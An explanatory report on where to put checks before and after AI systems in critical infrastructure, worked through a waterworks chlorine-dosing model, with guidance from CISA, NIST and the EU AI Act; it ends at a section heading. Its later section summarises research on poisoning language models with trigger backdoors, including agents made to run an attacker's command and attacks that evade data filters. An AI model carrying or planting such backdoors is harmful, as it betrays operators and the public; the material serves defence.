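# Upstream and downstream safeguards for AI in critical infrastructure

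## What upstream and downstream safeguards are

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure endangers public safety or essential services, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. Operators of these systems use AI models to forecast demand, spot failing equipment and, in some plants, set the controls. A model can go wrong because its training data were bad, somebody tampered with it, or a broken sensor feeds it bad readings. Checks to keep such errors from reaching the public can go in two places, before the model and after it.

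An *upstream safeguard* checks what goes into an AI system: its training data, the model as the supplier delivers it, or its live inputs, which are the readings or text the model receives while in service. A *downstream safeguard* checks what comes out: the model's output, usually a number or some text, or the action that follows from it. The action is the change a person or machine makes to the infrastructure because of the output.

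The designer of an upstream check has to define what counts as a bad input without knowing how the model will respond to it. A downstream check can examine the model's output, but there may be little time left before that output takes effect.

### One chlorine dose, from training data to tap

Suppose an AI model sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks every five minutes. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive in the water, and too much makes the water unpleasant or harmful to drink. The model sets about 100,000 doses a year, so even if it gets one in 10,000 wrong, it will make about ten errors a year.

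Real plants come close to this. K-water (2025), South Korea's state water company, describes a system that builds a model for each treatment process from one to three years of data, runs it every one to five minutes, and uses the results to control valve openings and dosing rates. The company completed a pilot at its Hwaseong plant in April 2022, according to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*. Human involvement in setting chemical injection rates is minimal, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's summary of a K-water presentation. By contrast, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, found no current use of AI to control physical equipment in the US water sector. But they relied on government reports and literature reviews, and the government sources on water were dated, so their finding is weak evidence about what plants were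 running.

The process that leads to a single chlorine dose begins with training data. The supplier, the company that builds or sells the AI system, trains a model on two years of the invented plant's records of sensor readings, how much chlorine the staff added, and how much remained in the water afterwards. It then delivers the model to the operator, the organisation that runs the plant. Once in use, the model receives new readings every five minutes. Kim, Song and colleagues built models to predict the chlorine remaining at one stage of a real treatment plant, using residual chlorine, water temperature, turbidity (cloudiness), pH, electrical conductivity, inflow and alkalinity. The invented plant can use the same inputs.

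The model uses one set of readings to produce an output, say 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre of water. To affect the water, this output must pass through *operational technology* (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes OT's basic unit as the control loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a command, and an actuator such as a valve or motor carries it out. At the waterworks, the controller is a small industrial computer that drives the chlorine pump. A supervisory control system gathers readings from the whole plant, displays them to the staff and sends targets to the controllers. A protection system is separate equipment that forces a safe state when a measurement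 crosses a fixed limit. Here, it would cut the power to the pump.

The controller has to convert the dose into a pump setting. At a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, a dose of 2 milligrams per litre requires 2 kilograms of chlorine an hour. If the plant stores its chlorine as a solution of 100 grams per litre, the action is to run the pump at 20 litres an hour.

A sensor further along then measures the chlorine left in the water. If the water takes half an hour to get there, the model will have set about six more doses before anyone learns the result of the first. Some effects take far longer. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023), a study of machine-learning predictions for drinking-water treatment, describes a real plant where chemical dosing changes the water pressure on a filter within 30 minutes, but the loss of filter efficiency from overdosing can take months to appear.

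A check can sit at any of the six points on this path.

| Point on the path | At the waterworks | A check that can sit there | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Two years of sensor and dosing records | Throw out records from weeks when a sensor was faulty | Upstream |
| Model | The model as delivered | Try it on storms missing from its training data; refuse delivery if the doses are wrong | Upstream |
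| Live inputs | Chlorine, pH, flow and other readings | Reject a pH reading that jumps faster than the water could change | Upstream |
| Output | A dose of 2 milligrams per litre | Reject a dose outside a fixed range | Downstream |
| Action | A pump setting of 20 litres an hour | Refuse any setting above a ceiling | Downstream |
| Water quality | Chlorine left in the treated water | Raise an alarm and stop the pump if the level is too high | Downstream |

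The checks in the last three rows catch different faults. Suppose the flow signal that reaches the controller reads double the true figure. The model's output of 2 milligrams is right and passes a check on the output, but the controller runs the pump at 40 litres an hour and the water gets 4 milligrams. A ceiling on the pump setting could catch that. Now suppose the flow signal is right, but a lorry has delivered a stronger chlorine solution, 150 grams per litre, and nobody has updated the controller. The output is right and the pump setting looks right, but the water gets 3 milligrams. Of the six checks, only measuring the water itself can reveal this mistake. That is the most direct downstream check because it measures the action's effect, but it is also the latest, because the chlorine is already in the water.

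### Two other meanings of the same words

The field has not yet settled on its terms. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a plan for guidance from NIST, lists harmonising key terms across AI and infrastructure among the work still to do. "Upstream" and "downstream", for example, can refer to position on the path from data to physical effect, but they have at least two other meanings.

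McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "upstream" for safety work on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and "downstream" for assessing a system in its context of use, the traditional work of safety engineers. In their view, people who work upstream try to shape how models develop so that the models are safe or aligned with human values, while people who work downstream think mainly about which faults lead to which hazards, and through what steps.

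This distinction is useful, but it does not specify where on the path a check should go. By their definition, the dosing model might have no upstream safety work behind it if the supplier trained it from scratch for one plant, without using a general-purpose model. McDermid, Jia and Habli allow for this by separating specific-purpose AI from general-purpose AI. They hold that how upstream safety frameworks feed into downstream ones matters in only one of the cases they distinguish.

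The other meaning comes from supply chains, where the supplier is upstream and the operator downstream. At the Hwaseong plant, for example, firms led by BizData supplied the algorithms that automate chemical dosing, according to Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, and K-water operates the plant.

The three meanings can classify the same safeguard differently. Suppose the operator's own engineers wrote the table's check on pH readings, based on what they know of the local river. The check is upstream by position because it examines a live input. McDermid, Jia and Habli would presumably call it downstream. They list input filters among upstream controls, but they are discussing the general-purpose model there, and this rule is based on the circumstances of one plant. It is also downstream in the supply-chain sense because the operator wrote it. If the supplier had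 written the identical rule, it would be upstream in the supply-chain sense, and the other two classifications would stay the same.

Ambiguity about the word "upstream" can lead to financial loss or worse. A contract under which "the supplier provides the upstream safeguards" might oblige the supplier to check the live readings, or it might mean only that whatever safeguards the supplier provides count as upstream. Both parties could sign it, each believing that the other was monitoring the sensors. A contract is safer if it states where on the path each safeguard sits and who is responsible for it. Position is the meaning that matters when deciding where to put a check, because it determines which faults the check can catch and how much time remains to respond.

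### Boundary cases

Some checks are hard to classify as upstream or downstream, even by position. Classifying them by what they can block, rather than by what they inspect, removes most of the difficulty.

An acceptance test is an upstream safeguard because it checks the model as delivered, even though it does so by examining outputs. Before the model enters service, the operator feeds it a few thousand past situations and examines the doses it proposes. None of those doses will reach a pump, so the only thing the operator can reject is the model itself.

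A simulation can be an upstream or a downstream safeguard. The Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology has demonstrated a system in which seven AI models predict the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together, at one-hour intervals. The system tests the predicted doses in a virtual copy of the plant before applying them to the real one, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*. Like an acceptance test, this check simulates what would happen, but it is downstream because it tests a particular dose that is about to be added to the water.

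Simulators are also used upstream. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) develops chlorination controllers using a surrogate, a learned model that stands in for the real pipe network. A controller that learns this way picks up the surrogate's errors, much as another model would pick up errors from bad records. Because the surrogate serves as training data, checking its accuracy is an upstream safeguard.

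A check on live sensor data is upstream, even though it runs during service, because it can reject a reading before the model uses it. It can be mistaken for a downstream check because both run around the clock and the same staff probably maintain them. An operator who takes "upstream" to mean "before the system goes live" may check the training data carefully but leave the live readings unchecked.

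Suppose the waterworks adds a language model assistant that searches the plant's manuals for relevant pages before answering questions from the staff. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A page that the search returns is a live input, just as a pH reading is, even if the manual is ten years old or the operator stores it in-house. A check that the page is current and comes from a trusted source is therefore upstream. The assistant's reply is an output, so a check on it is downstream. A check on the search request is also downstream if the assistant writes the request itself.

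The hardest case to classify is an output that becomes a later input. NIST's guide calls a control system "closed loop" when its output affects its input in a way that keeps the process on target. The waterworks is a closed loop because the dose changes the chlorine in the water, the sensor measures the chlorine, and the model uses that measurement to choose a later dose. The model may also receive its last dose directly as an input. "Upstream" and "downstream" describe the check on the dose rather than the dose itself. A check is downstream if it can stop the dose on its way to the pump and upstream if it can stop the same figure on its way back into the model, even if the code is identical.

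The loop also weakens the water-quality check. The staff may check the last dose with the same chlorine sensor that the model uses to set the next one. If that sensor starts to read low, the model raises the dose to compensate, and the staff find nothing wrong. A second sensor would avoid this problem, provided it does not have the same fault.

### Why the choice matters in infrastructure

A misplaced check in an office system often does little harm, because someone can notice the error and restore a backup. In operational technology (OT), NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second. A waterworks cannot recall water that people have already drunk, so the pump setting is the last point where a check on the chlorine dose can prevent harm rather than limit it.

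Old equipment limits where operators can add checks. NIST puts the life of ordinary office hardware at three to five years, whereas OT components commonly last 10 to 15 years and whole systems can last more than 20. A pump controller that old may not have the memory or computing power to run an extra check. The operator then has to put the check in the supervisory system or on a separate device, or replace the controller.

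Time limits narrow them further, because control loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. In the five minutes available at the waterworks, a check could run a short simulation or perhaps wait for a person to look at the dose. A loop that repeats every few milliseconds leaves no time for either. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that the AI itself may also be too slow for some control tasks.

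When a check rejects a reading or a dose, the pump still needs a setting for the next five minutes. Office staff can restart a faulty program, but OT engineers often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and people keep drinking the water in the meantime. The setting therefore has to come from a fallback, a simpler method of control that takes over from the AI. At the waterworks, this could be a fixed dose per litre that the staff chose in advance. Such a fallback is probably safe, but it responds less well to changes in the water, so a check that triggers it too often defeats the purpose of having the AI. If a check wrongly rejects one good dose in a hundred, the plant will switch to its fallback about a thousand times a year, or nearly three times a day.

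## Deciding what can be checked, in what time and by whom

A fixed range suits a chlorine dose, but nobody can check a demand forecast or a page of repair instructions that way. To find a check that suits a particular output, the operator can ask four questions about it:

- Can someone compare the output with a rule, a physical law or a second measurement before acting on it?
- Is the check faster than the harm?
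- Is there a safe fallback, and can the operator undo the action?
- Who has access to the point on the path where the check would go?

### How the answers affect placement

The waterworks might have a rule that the dose must stay between 1 and 4 milligrams per litre. Physical laws can also expose a bad output. Suppose an AI predicts that the level in a storage tank will rise by a metre in the next hour. If the tank has a surface area of 500 square metres and gains a net 100 cubic metres of water an hour, the level can rise by only 20 centimetres. A second measurement can be crude. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency for infrastructure, suggests training staff to check AI outputs against vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or with their own senses.

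Some of these comparisons let more errors through than others. If the right dose today is 2 milligrams, the rule above will still accept 1.2, which may be too little. A narrower range would have to depend on the state of the water, which the operator knows only from the live readings, and those readings may have caused the model's error. Where the available comparison is weak, the operator has to rely more on upstream safeguards.

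A check that runs before an action only has to finish before the delay disrupts the process. A check on the action's effect must allow staff to detect and correct an error before it causes harm. At the waterworks, the chlorine sensor shows the effect of a dose after half an hour, and the staff might need another ten minutes to stop the pump and close the outlet. If the water takes two hours to reach the first tap, they have 80 minutes to spare. If the water takes 25 minutes, the check can only reduce the number of people who drink it.

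An operator can sometimes slow the harm instead of speeding up the check. Suppose the controller lets the dose change by at most 0.2 milligrams every five minutes. If a faulty model calls for an increase from 2 milligrams to 5, the increase will take 75 minutes, and the sensor will show the rise long before then. But the same limit also slows a correct response to a storm.

The question about fallbacks has two parts because a fallback and an undo serve different purposes. A fallback lets the operator reject an output without knowing what the right one would have been. An undo lets the operator reverse an action after a bad output has passed the checks. CISA wants operators to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills. A manual fallback can therefore get worse when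 it isn't used, so the operator has to schedule practice.

Access alone can determine whether a check is possible. An operator cannot inspect training data that the supplier does not share, however useful the inspection would be.

### Seven kinds of output

The table applies the questions to seven outputs an AI might produce in infrastructure. A set-point is the target value for something a controller regulates, such as the chlorine dose. Configuration code is the settings or program engineers load into a controller or a piece of network equipment. The times are rough and may differ at a particular plant.

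| Output | What to compare it with before acting | Time from action to harm | Fallback and undo | Who can run the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-point: a chlorine dose | A fixed range; a limit on each change | Minutes to hours | A fixed dose; later doses can correct the tank but not the water people drank | Operator |
| Switching command: open a circuit breaker | Rules on which switches may open together; a calculation of the resulting power flows | Less than a second to minutes | Leave the switch alone; reclosing restores supply but does not repair damage | Operator |
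| Forecast: tomorrow's electricity demand | A simpler forecast; demand on similar days | Hours to days | The simpler forecast; spare capacity can cover some of the error | Operator for live inputs, supplier for training data |
| Alarm: pollution in river water | A second sensor; a laboratory sample | Minutes to days | Close the intake until the result is known; reopening it is easy | Operator |
| Maintenance advice: delay a pump's service | The maker's service interval; vibration readings | Weeks to months | The old schedule; staff can bring the service forward until the pump fails | Operator, with the pump's maker |
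| Written procedure: isolate a pump for repair | The approved manual; an engineer's walk-through | As soon as someone follows it | The approved manual; nobody can undo an injury | Operator's engineers |
| Configuration code: new controller settings | Tests on a spare device; the previous version | Seconds, or months if the fault needs rare conditions | The previous version, if the operator kept it and can still reach the device | Operator, or supplier if the device is locked |

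Set-points and switching commands both suit an automatic check, since a machine can quickly compare a number or a switch position with a rule. If the check misses a wrong set-point, the chlorine sensor gives the waterworks a second chance to catch the error. But a wrong switching command can do its damage before anyone sees the result, so nearly all the checking has to come before the switch moves.

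A forecast of tomorrow's demand is harder to check, because it can't be fully tested until tomorrow. Comparing it with a simpler forecast will expose a wildly wrong figure, but when the two disagree moderately, the AI may well be right, since the operator presumably bought it for its accuracy. The operator therefore has to rely on upstream checks, the model's past record and spare capacity. The operator can also check the decision that follows from the forecast, such as how many power stations to start.

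There is plenty of time to check an AI's maintenance advice, and the direction of an error matters more than its size. Servicing a pump too early wastes money, but servicing it too late may wreck it. A sensible operator would let the AI bring services forward but require a second opinion before any delay.

A written procedure can't be checked against an allowed range, so somebody has to read it. The most dangerous error may be a missing step, which readers can easily overlook unless they compare the procedure with the approved manual. Configuration code is easier to check because engineers can run it on a spare device and watch what it does. The fallback is to restore the old settings, but bad settings may cut the connection that engineers need to do this.

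### When a detector stays silent

The row for alarms covers only the alarms that sound. If a detector misses a spill, there is no alarm for downstream checks to examine, and the staff see nothing to distinguish the spill from a clean river.

Suppose a second AI at the waterworks checks the river water for pollution every five minutes, or about 100,000 times a year. Twenty short spills pass the intake that year, each visible in only one set of readings. The AI catches 15 and raises 200 false alarms. If the staff follow up all 215 alarms, they will find that 7% were real, but they will learn nothing about the five spills the AI missed.

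Random checks when the detector has raised no alarm hardly help. If staff took 1,000 laboratory samples a year at such times, they could expect to find a missed spill about once every 20 years.

The operator has to create situations in which the detector should raise an alarm. Engineers can replay the readings from past spills through a copy of the detector, or inject a harmless salt solution into the pipe that feeds the sensor. This takes many trials. A detector that misses one spill in 20 still has about a 5% chance of catching 60 test spills in a row, so a perfect score on 60 tests supports no stronger claim than roughly 95% detection. It is also weak evidence that the detector would catch pollutants that were not in the tests.

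Some other measures help with different causes of silence:

- The detector can send a signal every five minutes to confirm that it has received fresh readings and examined them. The staff can then tell a quiet detector from a dead one, although this does not reveal a detector that is working but wrong.
- A second detector can use different evidence, such as a fixed limit on the water's conductivity. It may catch what the AI misses, provided that both do not rely on the same sensor.
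- When staff or customers discover a spill by other means, engineers can go back to the logs and see whether the detector was silent at the time. Over several years this gives a count of real misses.
- Upstream, the supplier can check that the training data contain enough spills to learn from. CISA notes that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in industrial data.

CISA tells operators to know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and warns that people who over-rely on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it. But in its own worked example, where a fictional operator considers an AI that should detect generator failures 30 days ahead, the only risk named is that the operator may replace equipment too early. The assessment leaves out the risk that the AI will miss a failure. The accompanying advice on monitoring is to look for outliers in the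 predicted downtime, which could expose a strange recommendation but would not catch a model that returns ordinary figures for a generator about to fail.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA published this guidance on 3 December 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary and does not override existing legal duties.

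The guidance sorts uses of AI by the Purdue Model, a common scheme that ranks equipment by its distance from the physical process.

| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI that the guidance lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
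| 2 | Supervisory systems for one process | Finding early signs of equipment faults and alerting staff |
| 3 | Supervisory systems for a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs; recommending actions to staff |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Improving business processes with language models and AI agents; analysing plant and office data, including for threats |

According to the guidance, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant. Most of the uses listed produce alarms or advice, which people usually have time to examine. AI sits inside the equipment that acts only at level 1, and load balancing is the listed use closest to a model that sets a chlorine dose. The guidance will therefore help an operator with a dosing model less than one who wants to predict pump failures.

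The guidance has separate sections for data measures and failsafe measures, which correspond roughly to upstream and downstream safeguards. Under the data measures, operators should know where their training data are stored, control who can change them, and guard against deliberate or accidental poisoning. Much of the data section is about secrecy, such as keeping engineering drawings out of models hosted by outside companies. Secrecy matters, but it does not stop a faulty sensor from corrupting the training records.

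The failsafe section says operators should ensure that an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations. They should identify the new failure states the AI introduces and include ways to bypass or replace it in their safety and incident procedures. The monitoring section recommends logging inputs and outputs and setting safe operating bounds. The guidance does not specify those bounds or how to divide effort between data and failsafes, so it is more useful as a checklist than for choosing between the two.

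The guidance is firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. It considers them too unreliable because AI may invent a plausible but false answer and pass it to staff. It also notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same question can produce different replies. By "safety" the guidance means physical safety, and its examples of systems that can harm people include those that deliver chemicals, so the warning would cover a language model that chose the chlorine dose.

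An assistant that drafts a repair procedure is a less clear case, because a draft that specifies which valves to close contains safety decisions even if an engineer signs it. How much the signature helps depends on how well people review AI outputs, and the evidence on that is mixed. The guidance cites no error rate for language models, so better test scores from a newer model would not be enough to resolve the objection.

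### NIST's planned profile

More detailed American guidance is coming, but slowly. In April 2026 Sheh and Stanley set out NIST's plan for a profile, a version of its general AI risk management framework adapted to one field. The profile would point operators of critical infrastructure to particular practices, then help them pass on their requirements to developers and along the supply chain.

The plan mentions both upstream and downstream safeguards. Its examples include plant monitoring systems that resist manipulated inputs and watch for conditions they have not been verified for, robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers, which always respond to the same situation in the same way, and optimisation systems that degrade gracefully and alert their human supervisors. Sheh and Stanley also list deterministic behaviour among the stringent requirements of infrastructure, which is a difficult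 standard for a language model with built-in randomness to meet.

NIST appears not to have published a draft of the profile by early October 2026. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency is also revising version 1.0 of the framework, on which the profile is based. It is updating its guide to OT security as well, and *NIST Seeks Public Comments on OT Cybersecurity Guide Update* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the new edition would cover AI and machine learning. For now, the concept note shows operators which subjects NIST considers important but contains no procedure to follow.

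### Dividing the duties between supplier and operator

The supplier usually has the training data, and the operator has the live inputs and the actions, so each can run checks that the other cannot. At the waterworks, the supplier can check whether a data-cleaning program deleted every storm from the records, and the operator can check whether somebody has replaced the pH sensor with a different type.

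There are exceptions. An operator that builds its own model holds everything. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier receives the live inputs, and the operator may see only the dose that comes back. A controller may also come with AI built in. CISA advises operators to demand details of such features and to keep the ability to disable them, and the contract should cover both.

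Finding some faults takes information from both the operator and the supplier. If the waterworks starts drawing from a second river, the operator knows about the change, but only the supplier knows whether the training data included similar water. The supplier may also learn from another customer that the model underdoses in cold weather. CISA says that vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A supplier who has promised only to deliver a working model might not think to pass this information on.

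The division also means that neither side can reconstruct an incident alone, since the operator has the sensor logs and the supplier knows what changed in the latest version of the model. Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents called for clear responsibilities across vendors and for access to useful evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. They also warned that failures of AI agents, which take actions on their own, may unfold faster than people can respond. The operator and supplier therefore need to agree beforehand on who may switch off an agent.

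### Duties and dates in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of this division into law. It calls the supplier a provider and the operator a deployer, and it reserves many of its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, point 2, these include AI systems that suppliers intend as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

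Four articles matter most for placement:

- Article 10 is upstream. The supplier has to develop the model from training, validation and testing data that meet the Act's quality criteria.
- Article 15 requires the supplier to achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It covers both placements, because it deals with data poisoning and also mentions backup and fail-safe plans.
- Article 14 is mainly downstream. The supplier has to design the system so that people can oversee it, override its outputs and stop it.
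- Article 26 binds the operator at both ends. The operator has to assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor it in service. So far as the operator controls the live inputs, it must also make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

This corresponds fairly closely to who has access to what. But none of the four articles specifically requires a separate protection system, such as the one that can cut power to the chlorine pump.

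Whether the dosing model is high-risk depends on the definition of "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, redefined the term. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

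A supplier might sell the dosing model as a way to save chlorine, which sounds like optimisation. The operator could reply that a wrong dose can make people ill. The supplier might answer that the plant's protection system would stop the pump first, so a failure of the model endangers nobody. The new definition does not settle whether this argument holds. If regulators accepted it, a good downstream safeguard would release the supplier from the legal duty to check the training data.

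Railways are not on the Annex III list. The Act deals with rail and aviation equipment in a different annex, and most of its duties do not apply directly to these products. The European Union expects the laws for those sectors to adopt corresponding requirements eventually. For systems it does cover, the Act also applies to companies outside the Union if someone in the Union uses the system's output, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

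The amending regulation also postponed the duties, which for systems in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The main reasons the lawmakers gave were that the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

Systems already in use get more relief. A supplier that has lawfully put even one unit of a model on the market before the new date can keep selling units of the same type without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the same design on new data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may matter to publicly owned waterworks.

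Even after December 2027, an operator should not assume that an outsider has inspected the training data. Of the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones currently involve independent assessment bodies under the Act. An operator who wants to know what data a dosing model was trained on will have to ask the supplier, and should do so before signing the contract.

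## Checking the training data and the model before use

The supplier or operator, whichever holds the training data, can check the data and the resulting model in seven steps. The order matters because a later step often can't make up for an earlier one. For example, a model can score very well on test records whose units are wrong in the same way as those in the training records.

| Step | A fault it can catch | What the staff see if the fault gets through |
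|---|---|---|
| 1. Record where the data came from | Another plant's records mixed in with the waterworks' own | Doses that would suit different water |
| 2. Sign and hash the data | A change to the records after collection | Perhaps nothing, until the conditions in the altered records return |
| 3. Check labels, units and sensors | A flow meter that changed units halfway through | Doses that are wrong in a consistent direction |
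| 4. Compare the data with the conditions expected in service | No storms in the records | Months of good doses, then a run of bad ones |
| 5. Test the model on held-out and rare cases | A model that has memorised its training data | Accuracy well below the supplier's figure from the first week |
| 6. Verify that the installed model is the tested one | An old version, or the wrong settings file | Different doses from those in the acceptance test, for the same readings |
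| 7. Repeat all this after every retraining | A new version that is worse in cold weather | Trouble that starts with an update, or in the first cold spell after it |

### Recording the origin and proving that nothing changed

At the waterworks, the record of origin would list which sensor produced each column, who exported the file and when, and what any cleaning program removed. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends keeping this history in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit, so no single person could change earlier entries unnoticed.

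A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. If one reading in the file changes, so does the code. A digital signature shows who vouched for the file. The plant would hash its two-year file, sign the hash and send both the file and the signed hash to the supplier. Just before training, the supplier would hash the file again to check that it hadn't changed. If the check fails, NSA advises the supplier to abort the training and audit the whole database. When the supplier deletes a week of bad readings, the shortened file becomes a new version, and the person who made the change signs it.

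A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since it was first hashed. The plant should therefore hash the data as close to the sensors as it can. Somebody still has to check the readings for faults, because the hash will match even if a broken pH probe produced them.

### Wrong labels, wrong units and broken sensors

A label is the answer a model learns to give, which for the dosing model is the dose the staff chose. Labels can be wrong for ordinary reasons. If the dosing log switches to summer time and the sensor log doesn't, half the year's doses will be paired with readings from the wrong hour. A maintenance crew may also have run the pump at full speed to flush it, which would be logged as a very large dose.

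Engineers can catch some of these errors by checking the records against chlorine delivery notes. A recorded average of 2 kilograms of chlorine an hour comes to about 17.5 tonnes a year. If the plant bought 25 tonnes that year, the dose or flow records are probably wrong. If they are right, someone should check for a leak.

Wrong units are hard to spot because each number looks plausible on its own. A flow of 278 litres a second is also 1,000 cubic metres an hour. If a model was trained on readings in litres a second and someone reconfigures the meter to report cubic metres an hour, the model will immediately start treating ordinary flows as a flood. NSA lists a change of units among the causes of drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions in service move away from those in the training data.

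A program can easily find a stuck sensor because the sensor repeats the same value to the last decimal place. A dirty probe's readings drift slowly away from the true value, and engineers need laboratory samples to notice the drift.

NSA also recommends anomaly detection, which removes statistically odd readings before training. At a waterworks, a severe storm may make the river 50 times cloudier than usual, so an automatic filter could delete the readings from every storm and leave only calm-weather data. It is safer to delete a reading only when there is evidence that the sensor failed, and to have an engineer review the proposed deletions.

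### Conditions missing from the records

Two years of five-minute records come to about 210,000 rows, but these may not adequately cover the conditions that occur in service. To check, engineers can list the conditions they expect, such as the coldest water, the cloudiest river and the highest demand, and count how often each occurs in the data. The list has to come from people who have run the plant. CISA likewise considers operators' expertise necessary for building a good industrial dataset.

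The number of separate events matters more here than the number of rows. Suppose 240 of the rows, or 20 hours of data, come from severe storms. If they cover only three storms, the training data contains only three examples of how a storm develops. Missing combinations of conditions are even easier to overlook. The records may include storms and cold spells but no storm during a cold spell, when chlorine also works more slowly.

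Electricity forecasters encountered such a gap during Winter Storm Elliott in 2022. The supplier may be able to fill a gap like this with records from a similar plant or with simulated data. Otherwise, the operator can accept the model only for conditions covered by its training data and use the fallback for the rest, provided that a live check can detect unfamiliar inputs. The EU's duty on data quality may push suppliers of high-risk systems to make this comparison anyway.

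### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data to change how a model behaves. One form, the backdoor, is especially hard to find by testing because the model behaves normally until a particular cue, called the trigger, appears in its input.

Earlier research on language models assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and the larger ones generally received more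 text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the team could measure it without training the models further.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create a backdoor, but 250 worked on every size of model tested, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text.

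Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. This undercuts advice that NSA had published five months earlier, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. NSA limited the advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but 250 documents is few.

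Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

In follow-up work, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more complex behaviour, in which an AI agent runs a command chosen by the attacker. In the main experiments, poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, or roughly 500,000 documents. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user might type, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so on about 10%. All the later training data were clean, and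 the poisoned models scored about as well as unpoisoned ones on capability tests. In five training runs with only 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never ran the command.

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests the opposite. In that study, the poison made models favour one name over another, and later training removed more of this bias from larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one with 1.3 billion. Both results could be right, because the two studies tested very different behaviours.

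It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned examples or their percentage matters more. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden preference for a target such as the United Kingdom, and how well this worked depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the amount of clean data mattered when there were 500 poisoned examples, but 1,500 still had a strong effect when mixed with up to 400,000 clean ones. There is therefore no known number or percentage of poisoned examples that an operator can treat as safe.

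Filtering may not solve the problem either. Draganov and colleagues built an attack that survived 11 defences that filter or rewrite the training data, including a filter designed with exact knowledge of how the attack worked. They recommend combining records of where the data came from with audits of both the dataset and the trained model. Hu and colleagues, who study an upstream threat, consider a downstream safeguard more practical: checking an agent's actions before they run, since nobody can guarantee clean data.

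None of these experiments used a model trained on sensor readings, so the figure of 250 does not carry over to the dosing model. To alter the plant's records, an attacker also has to get into the computers of the plant or its supplier, whereas anyone can publish a web page. The operator has more reason to worry about the language model assistant that answers questions from the plant's manuals, because it probably learned from public text. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and the NSA reports that an attacker can buy enough expired ones to poison a dataset for as little as $60.

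But a small share of bad data could also matter a great deal in the dosing model. The 240 storm rows are only 0.11% of the records. Someone who corrupted just those rows would control all of the model's training data on storms, but its average accuracy would hardly change. A sensor that fails whenever the river is very cloudy could do the same damage by accident.

### How much a clean test proves

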